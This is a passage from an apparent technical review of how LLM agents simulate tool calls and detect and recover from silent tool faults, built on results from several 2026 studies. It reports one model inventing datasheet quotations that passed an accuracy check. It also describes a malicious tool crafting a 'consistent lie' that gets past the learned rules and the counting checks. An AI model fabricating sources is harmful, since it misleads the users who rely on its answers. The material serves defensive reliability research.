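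This hybrid gives the simulator real facts to start from, but the simulator still handles the calls that models predict worst. In EnvSimBench, the models almost always correctly predicted when a call would change nothing, but usually mispredicted the changes when there were any. Simulating one or two changes is therefore safer than simulating a long series. For common changes with known effects, such as cancelling a booking, a developer can also write a small program to update the state instead of using a language model.

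The real and simulated data must also be consistent. Suppose the agent simulates cancelling a booking and then looks up the customer's bookings in the real database. The booking is still there, so the plan appears to have failed. To avoid wrongly rejecting the plan, the simulator must apply its simulated changes to each real result before the planner sees it.

A call that only reads data may still incur a fee, use up a daily limit or expose private information. Some tools change data while appearing only to read it, for example by marking a message as read. A real result can also go out of date. Someone else may buy the last seat between planning and booking, so the agent should repeat any lookup the booking depends on just before it books.

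### Agents can misuse an accurate simulation

An accurate simulator helps only if the agent uses it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, published in January 2026, tested this with nine models that could decide when to simulate. In four interactive tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, the simulator was a copy of the task environment. Its predictions were therefore accurate, so any harm had to come from how the agent used them.

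| Model | Tasks in which it simulated at least once | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Of the nine models, six did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%, but on two of the other tasks it rose only slightly or fell. When the instructions required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task.

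The study also tested questions about images, with a video model producing the simulated views. GPT-5 never used the simulator on these questions, and most other models used it on less than 10% of them, but the two Llama models used it on more than a third. Access to the simulator changed each model's average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The study describes three points at which agents failed. They made poor choices about what to simulate, for example by making vague requests or simulating unnecessarily. They misread ambiguous results. They also failed to use predictions to make progress, often planning repeatedly without acting. Agents that simulated more often also failed more often, though this may be partly because harder tasks prompted more simulation.

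Agents also tended to simulate a single idea to confirm it. If the idea was wrong, a plausible simulation could make them more certain of it. The study recommends simulating several alternatives and comparing the results with what the agent observes.

These results may not apply fully to tool pipelines. The tasks were games, robot control and image questions, and the models are older than those in many current agents. Gecko and ARTIS also avoid part of the problem because they simulate selectively and evaluate the result in a separate step.

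### Showing the agent only confident predictions

Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, built a system called WorldEvolver that does this. It stores what really happened after each action and looks up similar actions when it makes a new prediction. When a prediction turns out to be wrong, it writes a rule to avoid the same mistake. It then calculates a confidence score from the probabilities that the model gave to the $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in its prediction:

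$$q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$. The agent receives the prediction only if $q$ reaches a threshold, which was typically very close to 1, and otherwise acts without it. The method relies on confident predictions usually being right, which was generally true in these tests but may not be true of every tool.

The tests used two text-based worlds, one with household tasks and one with science experiments. Agents had five attempts at each task, and the table shows how many tasks they completed at least once. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting an agent to reason before it acts.

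| World and prompting method | Gemma 4 26B alone | With WorldEvolver | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, ReAct | 23.9% | 26.1% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Household, ReflAct | 26.1% | 27.6% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Science, ReAct | 44.4% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| Science, ReflAct | 42.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Gemma improved in all four cases and GPT-5.4-mini in two. The household world had 134 tasks and the science world 90, so most of these differences are only two to four tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap throughout. The evidence that predictions help is weak, especially for the stronger model. The evidence for hiding doubtful predictions is more consistent, because success was lower in all eight cases when the researchers turned this feature off. Two earlier prediction methods did worse than no predictions in most cases, and one of them lowered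 GPT-5.4-mini's success in the household world from 50.0% to 30.6%.

Predictions improved much more than plans did. In the science world, WorldEvolver raised the share of Gemma's predictions that matched reality exactly from 0.4% to 51.6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed rose by only about eight percentage points. One reason is that a prediction matters only if it changes what the agent does, and Gemma changed its intended action after just 5% to 17% of the predictions it saw. An agent can also recover from a bad prediction once it sees the real result, if the action was reversible.

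### Training on simulated faults

A simulator that returns only clean results can also make a plan look more robust than it is. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy agents lose when conditions are less tidy. They took 199 single-turn requests from existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented problem with real agents or on published research. They tested 21 models, mostly small open ones.

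| What they altered | Number of types | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or tool descriptions | 4 | Typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Information for choosing between tools | 6 | A name that wrongly suggests a tool is fast or cheap | About 40 points |
| Response to the first call | 6 | A timeout or a login error | About 30 points |

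Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points when the first call failed, compared with 29 for Qwen3-8B.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 3,900 altered examples and compared it with a model trained the same way on unaltered examples. Accuracy on altered requests rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, while accuracy on the original requests stayed about the same. The loss from misleading information about tools fell from 45 to 33 points.

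The loss from failed calls also fell, from 32 to 23 points, although the training included no failed calls. The researchers think the model had learned to be more persistent. Across the tests with failed calls, the number of times it gave up without trying again fell from 380 to 240. Its wrong calls also rose from 428 to 462, so part of the extra persistence was wasted.

Persistence is a good response to a timeout, but it doesn't help an agent notice a wrong price. All six altered responses were visible failures, so this experiment didn't test silent faults, which a simulator could also produce. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes telling a simulator to return partial results, so that the agent has to make further calls to get the rest. It reports that training with controlled simulations of this kind improved agents more than training in real environments alone.

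### When a simulation adds information

Whether an approval tells the agent anything depends on how much more often the simulator approves good plans than bad ones. In terms of odds (the probability that a plan will work divided by the probability that it will fail), the rule is

$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{plan works})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{plan fails})}$$

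With Gecko's rates, the fraction is 0.913/0.125, or about 7.3, so an approval would raise the chance that one of GPT-4o's plans is right from 61% to about 92%. For the misheard dose, the fraction is close to 1 because the simulated recogniser writes "fifteen" whether or not the real one will make a mistake. An approval then barely changes the chance that the plan is right.

The fraction can rise well above 1 when the simulator has something the planner lacks, such as current data from real lookups, a record of the tool's past behavior, or exact rules like those of the SIMMER kitchen. A simulator that is the same model with the same information can't supply a fact the model never had, but it can still help if it makes the model work out a consequence it had overlooked. GPT-5.4 avoided many cooking errors this way.

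A developer can estimate the fraction by simulating plans that have already run with the real tools and comparing the simulator's verdicts with what happened. The sample should include plans that failed because a tool returned a wrong result, as well as plans that were themselves mistaken. Otherwise the simulator may score well without being tested on silent faults.

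## Checking each real result before the next step uses it

If the real recogniser returns "fifty" where the simulated one wrote "fifteen", the agent can still catch the error by checking the real transcript before translating it. Any such check compares the result with something else, such as the tool's schema, a rule about values, an independent source or a second model's assessment. A check that uses more information about the right answer can catch more silent faults, but it usually takes more resources.

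### Type and format checks

A type and format check is an ordinary program that compares a result with the schema. It takes almost no compute and catches a missing field or text where a number belongs, but it accepts any wrong value of the right type. It can also raise many false alarms. An early schema-only detector in *Outcome Monitors* caught 55% of the silent faults in ToolMaze and wrongly flagged 18% of clean results.

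A valid format is weak evidence that the content is right. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, had a language model write input files for a program that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. With documentation and examples in the prompt, all 20 files matched the program's schema, but none produced an acceptable simulation. Even when another program repaired the files' structure, their starting conditions or well settings were wrong.

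Enforcing a format can even cause a fault. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from component datasheets. One configuration forced the model to write in the answer format from the first word, which prevented it from calling tools. The model gave the right values anyway, but it invented quotations from datasheets it had never opened. These answers passed the accuracy test, and the problem was visible only in a log of tool calls.

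Checking the format of the request can be more useful than checking the result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of them ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered search, up to 691 times too large, with a success status code.

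Dip and colleagues then gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine such databases. The agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. When software checked each request against the database's published parameter list and rejected unknown parameters, wrong counts fell to 21.0%, and correct counts rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The rejection gives the agent an explicit error that it can fix, where the fault would otherwise be silent. The check doesn't catch a valid filter with a mistyped value, or a wrong filter inside a free-text search string.

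### Rules about values

An outcome contract can catch a value that has the right type but makes no sense, such as a negative price. A stronger kind of rule relates several results to one another. If a database counts the records that match condition $A$, those that also match $B$ and those that do not must add up to the total:

$$N(A \wedge B) + N(A \wedge \neg B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue has 120 human tissue samples, of which 30 are from the liver. A query for liver samples should return 30 and a query for all the others should return 90, which add up to 120. If the database ignores the liver filter, both queries return 120, and the sum of 240 reveals the fault. Checking the first result alone could not reveal it, because 120 is a plausible count.

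This check takes two extra queries for each condition it tests. It gives no false alarms if every record either matches a condition or doesn't, but records with missing values or totals that change between queries can break the equation. It also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. For instance, a database that matches only the beginnings of words may give wrong counts that still add up.

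A result can satisfy a rule and still not be what the user asked for. In one of the carbon storage problems, the user asked for injection at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring. The model wrote input files that specified 5 or 10 kg per second, with no stop to the injection. The simulated increase in stored carbon dioxide matched the amount injected, so the result passed the mass-balance rule. Taverniers and colleagues caught the error by comparing the rate and dates with the user's request.

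### Outcome Monitors

Writing rules by hand for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work. *Outcome Monitors*, published in August 2026, instead derives outcome contracts from records of runs where the tools worked properly. For each tool, a program notes which fields always appear and their types, then looks for other regularities. It accepts a rule only if the rule holds in every example and there are enough examples.

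| Rule | Examples needed | A result that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats a value from the call | 2 | The agent asks about one flight and receives another |
| A number is always positive | 3 | A price of −$49 |
| A field takes one of a few values (at most eight) | 4 | An order status that the shop doesn't use |
| Two numbers follow a fixed linear relation | 4 | Celsius and Fahrenheit readings that disagree |
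| One date never comes after another | 2 | A last update before the record's creation |

For ToolMaze, the program found 15,041 rules in fault-free runs of 400 tasks. To keep the test fair, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups and tested each group with rules from the other four. Building all the rules took less than two seconds and required no calls to a language model.

When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result on unchanged and attaches a note. One such note, slightly simplified, reads:

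```
status           inconsistent
field            celsius_now
expected         integer
observed         string
recovery tools   the same weather tool, or another provider's forecast
```

The agent can retry, use another tool, look for confirmation or ignore the note. The researchers left this choice to the agent because a learned rule may be wrong, and this way a mistaken note doesn't rule out any option. This also makes the experiment easier to interpret, since any recovery comes from the agent's own decisions.

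The main test used 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults, and four DeepSeek and Qwen models. Adding the notes raised completion from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%), though most runs still failed. Of the runs that had failed without the notes, 62 now succeeded, while seven that had succeeded now failed. The agents already had ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt, so the notes helped beyond what the prompt did alone.

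A second test used retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Completion rose by 14.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 12.0 for V4 Pro. For Flash, the whole gain came from runs with invalid order statuses, where it completed 20 of 50 with the notes, up from 6 without them. When the amounts in an order did not add up, it completed 35 of 50 runs with or without the notes. Agents could usually finish those tasks despite the fault, which left less for the notes to improve. The researchers chose faults that their rules could express, so this test shows whether the notes help, but not how many faults the rules find.

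### What the learned rules detect

In a separate audit on ToolMaze, the learned rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of clean results. If false alarms are independent, a run of ten calls has about a 13% chance of at least one. In 114 fault-free runs, the notes did not change the total number of completed tasks, but five runs succeeded only with the notes and five only without them.

Detection fell to about 46% for faults written from published incident reports by someone who had not seen the rules. The rules caught 83% of the faults in structured values, such as a field in the wrong position, but only 22% of those in plausible text. They caught none of the eight truncated results.

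The notes did not change completion in this test, but completion was a poor measure of the damage. Without notes, at least 27 of the 122 traceable runs carried a corrupted value into a later call or the final answer, and the benchmark counted 17 of those 27 as completed.

Learned rules are even weaker at catching a wrong count. When Dip and colleagues tested the method on such faults, the rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. The rules can miss a count of 120 that should be 30 because both are positive whole numbers in the right field.

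### Why the list of recovery tools matters

A note contains a warning and a list of tools to try, and a control experiment tested the warning with and without the list. Two DeepSeek models each attempted 57 tasks with no notes, with a general warning on every tool result, and with the same warning plus the list. They completed 29 of 114 runs without notes, 30 with the warning alone and 43 with the warning and the list, so the gain depended on the list.

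The list gave the agents new information, because none of the 270 tool descriptions named a substitute. This may also explain why the notes worked even though a plain reminder to check results had almost no effect in Kraishan's test. A developer might get part of the benefit without a detector by naming each tool's substitutes in its description.

In another comparison, notes that explained the fault worked no better than notes with a general caution when both included the list. That comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so a clear explanation may still help somewhat. The detector does give the agent far fewer notes, with 80 to 91 per model over 57 tasks, compared with about 600 when every result carried one.

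### Comparison with an independent source

Comparing a result with a second source can reveal a wrong value that looks plausible and breaks no rule, unless both sources share the error. Calling the same tool again is a weak form of this check. Dip and colleagues sent every call twice and used the second response. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, this completed 60.4% of tasks, more than their own system did. On their main benchmark, where faults persisted, it left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as no check. It also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so an agent should use it only for calls that change nothing.

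An answer can also be checked against the document it is supposed to come from. Ye and Lin gave agents the wrong datasheet and checked whether each quotation appeared in the right one. All 11 quotations that the agents recorded failed the check. Searching for the exact words takes little compute, but it can reject an accurate paraphrase.

Checking a value against an independent source may require another call, a fee or a delay. If the two values disagree, at least one is wrong, but the agent can't tell which without a third source, a reason to trust one of the two, or a person to ask. The user's own request is often the best reference for what the user wanted, and the agent can consult it without another call, fee or delay.

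### Comparing the transcript with the spoken text

In the speech chain, the agent can compare the transcript with the sentence it sent to the text-to-speech tool. One possible test is a limit on word error rate (WER), but WER treats every word as equally important. The table compares a 10% WER limit with an exact match on numbers and names, using possible transcripts of the sentence about Dr. Reyes and the 15 mg dose, which has 11 spoken words.

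| Error in the transcript | WER | 10% limit | Exact match on numbers and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fifty" for "fifteen" | 9.1% | Accepts | Rejects |
| "rays" for "Reyes" | 9.1% | Accepts | Rejects |
| "the" missing | 9.1% | Accepts | Accepts |
| "the" and "to" missing | 18.2% | Rejects | Accepts |
| "removed" for "moved" | 9.1% | Accepts | Accepts |

The WER limit accepts the wrong dose and rejects a transcript that has lost only two small words. A stricter limit of 5% doesn't solve the problem, because this sentence would fail after any single error, while one wrong dose in a 40-word message would still pass with a WER of 2.5%. The exact match compares 50 with 15, so it catches the wrong dose in a message of any length.

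The program should first convert both texts to a common form, so that "15 mg" matches "fifteen milligrams" and "6 pm" matches "six p m". It should also keep each number with its unit and in its original order, or it would miss a transcript that swapped the doses of two drugs. An exact match cannot catch the error in the last row of the table, where "removed" changes the instruction without changing a number or a name, so a high-stakes message also needs a comparison of meaning.

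The same check works on the translation. The Spanish sentence should contain 15 mg and a time equivalent to 6 pm. This catches errors from both the recogniser and the translator, but checking the transcript first shows which tool made the mistake. Names are harder to match after translation into a language with a different script.

For a recorded call, there may be no original text to compare with the transcript, so the recogniser's confidence becomes more useful. The recogniser should pass on a score for each word, because an average can hide one low score. If ten words score 99% and "fifty" scores 55%, the average is 95%. A rule based on the lowest score among numbers and names would flag "fifty", and the agent could ask the speaker to confirm the dose. Confidence scores would not reveal a text-to-speech error, since a recogniser may give a high score to a clearly spoken "fifty".

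### A second model's judgement

A second language model can read a result and decide whether it makes sense, without a separate rule for every tool. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component that does this after a tool call, looking for responses that have a success code but contain text like "Service under maintenance". This works when the response contains a clue that a person would recognise, which a wrong but plausible price does not.

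Controlled tests can make content checks look more reliable than they are. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a system that checked the content of results let no plausible errors through, compared with 13.2% to 17.6% for methods without verification. The paper reports this result only for the kinds of fault planted in the test.

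In experiments by Dip and colleagues, a judge model helped little without outside evidence. Even when software blocked the results the judge doubted, 70.8% of the agents' answers were wrong. When the same judge was given the database's answers to the extra counting queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones, and blocking then reduced wrong answers to 6.1%.

A second model can be expensive too. *Outcome Monitors* compared its notes with a reviewer model that examined each call up to five times before it ran. The notes raised completion by 15.0 points and cost by 7%. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and cost by 498%. The reviewer was unlikely to catch a faulty result because it checked calls before the tool returned anything.

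A checker can also make the same error it is supposed to find. *SpeechQE* (Han, Duh and Carpuat, 2024), an early study of automatic quality ratings for speech translation, gives an example in Spanish. The speaker said that someone called Carpanedo had competed in two races of the *campeonato*, or championship, but this was translated as "Calpaniado" competing in two races of "the camp".

One checker transcribed the audio and compared the translation with its transcript. Its recogniser had also written "Calpaniado", and had replaced *campeonato* with *campamento* ("camp"). Because the translation matched this faulty transcript, the checker rated it 0.932 out of 1. A metric given the correct transcript and a human translation produced a score of 0.611, and a checker that worked directly from the audio produced 0.497. The translator and the checker's recogniser were two sizes of the same model,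 Whisper, which may be why they made the same mistakes.

The problem is worse if the checker receives the same transcript as the translator. "50 mg" is a correct translation of "fifty milligram", so a good checker should give it a high score even if the transcript is wrong.

Using the audio instead of an automatic transcript helped only slightly on average. In a test on technical talks, the audio-based checker's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.509, compared with 0.503 for the best checker that used an automatic transcript. The best text-based checker reached 0.580 with a correct transcript, so an agent that has the user's original sentence should give the checker that sentence.

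### Advising the agent or blocking the next step

When a check fails, the software can warn the agent or withhold the result. Dip and colleagues compared these responses using seven open-weight models. The agents had to count catalogue records that matched two or three conditions, and the faults produced the same wrong count every time. The table shows the results when the software ran the counting check and responded in different ways.

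| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when the tool was faulty | Correct answers when the tool worked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the number. Letting the agents leave the question open helped a great deal, but wrong answers still ranged from none to 59% depending on the model. More capable models also varied. With a warning alone, GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. Withholding the count kept wrong answers to at most 1.4% for each of the three GPT-5.6 models tested.

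Blocking avoids wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. When the tool was faulty, blocking reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the rest were "cannot be determined". If a quarter of the runs had a faulty tool, the system would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while agents without a check would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. The figures also depend on the type of fault. On six types that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing their system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

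Automatic repairs can also be wrong. On the new faults, a version that recounted by another route returned 79 correct counts, compared with 41 for the version that withheld doubtful ones. But it also returned 102 wrong counts instead of 53, and 49 of its wrong repairs were labeled as verified by the software.

Warning the agent about a flagged result, instead of blocking it, makes the most sense when the check is uncertain. Suppose 1% of 10,000 tool results contain a silent fault. At the rates measured for the learned rules, the detector would flag about 80 of the 100 faulty results and 138 of the 9,900 clean ones, so blocking every flagged result would stop more good results than bad ones. A warning lets the agent keep a good result, and the ToolMaze tests show that it can also help the agent find another tool.

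Dip and colleagues' system therefore withholds a result that fails an exact check, such as the counting equation, but only warns when a result fails a learned rule. That is a sensible default for reading data. Before an action that the agent cannot undo, it is reasonable to pause even for an uncertain warning, because a short delay does less harm than a wrong payment. In the speech chain, a mismatch between 15 mg and 50 mg is definite enough to justify blocking the transcript. The user can still get an answer, because the agent can translate the original text instead.

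### Results that someone has crafted to pass

Rules learned from honest runs offer weak protection against an attacker, who can choose a false value that looks normal. If a rule requires prices to be positive, a false price of $49 will pass. An accidental error is less likely to satisfy the counting equation, but an attacker who controls the database and expects the check can report 60 liver samples and 60 others, which still add up to 120. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that such a "consistent lie" passes their check, and *Outcome Monitors* excludes malicious tools from its claims. Protection requires evidence that the attacker does not control, such as a price from a separate provider or the user's own record of the dose.

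### Training agents to recover

A check is more useful if the agent responds well when a result fails it. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 examples of tool use with failures and recoveries. They inserted failures into existing runs and had GPT-5 write suitable responses, such as retrying, changing the format, switching tools or stopping. When a trained agent encounters an error, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies the matching remedy.

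Recovery rose from 23.75% to 89.68% for Gemma 3 12B and from 21.83% to 79.77% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the stored remedies, the trained Gemma model recovered 61.4% of the time and the trained Llama model 48.6%, so training and retrieval both contributed. Gemma also took more steps, averaging about 3.2, up from about 2.1.

These recovery rates probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. GPT-5 wrote the training responses, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to match GPT-5's standard for a good recovery. Also, most of the failures were explicit, and the system starts searching for a remedy only when it detects an error.

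*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on its own mistakes. In the standard method, GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails in the same way, none is above average and the model learns nothing. Fission-GRPO takes a failed attempt, adds an error message, and has the model make several new attempts from that point. Some of these usually succeed, so training can favour them.

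On multi-turn tasks from version 4 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B scored 42.75% after standard GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Its rate of recovery from errors rose by an average of 5.7 points. Fission-GRPO used specific error messages, written by another model that saw the correct call and was instructed not to reveal it. When every failure got the same general message instead, the score fell to 44.00%.

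Neither method helps an agent notice a silent fault, because both start from an error message. A check could supply that message, as the notes from Outcome Monitors do, and a trained agent might then respond better than an untrained one. Neither study tested this combination.

### Finding the first wrong step

After a check fails, the agent may repair the wrong step. If it finds "50 mg" in the Spanish text and runs the translator again on the same transcript, it will probably get 50 mg again. It has to trace the number back to the recogniser, correct the transcript and rerun only the steps that used it.

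*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests whether an agent can explain what went wrong in a partly completed plan and write a corrected one. Its 10,626 plans are graphs with parallel branches, and their errors cover 14 types, including missing dependencies, wrong tools and invalid parameters. In the easier cases, the error occurred in the latest round, while in the harder ones it has already affected later rounds or the plan also contains other errors.

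A language model graded most of the 15 criteria, which cover the new plan's structure, the diagnosis and the quality of the repair. Its grades matched human reviewers' grades about 81% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.2 out of 100 on the easier cases and 66.9 on the harder ones. The tested models still completed between 89% and 95% of the tasks, often with unnecessary calls. A model can therefore have a high completion rate and still recover poorly, which matters more when each extra call costs money or changes a record.

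Models were generally better at diagnosis than at repair. On the easier cases, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 for diagnosis and 41.2 for its new plans. These averages cover several criteria, so they do not show how often a model identified the first wrong step. Guan and colleagues examined two models by error type, and redundant calls were the hardest errors for both to diagnose. Such calls usually succeed, so they leave no error message to trace.

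Training on pairs of better and worse repairs raised Qwen3-8B's average from 43.9 to 49.1 on the easier cases. This gain may be inflated because the same kind of grading had selected the training examples, but measures that did not depend on the grader also improved. The share of invalid plans fell from 10.25% to 5.90%, and task completion rose from 91.8% to 94.3%.

An agent can trace an error only if the earlier results are still available. For the speech chain, the agent must keep the original sentence, the audio, the transcript with its confidence scores, the translation, and a record of which output each step used. If the word is "fifteen" in the audio but "fifty" in the transcript, the error occurred in the recogniser. If the word is "fifty" in the audio too, running the recogniser again won't help, and the agent has to go back to the text-to-speech step.
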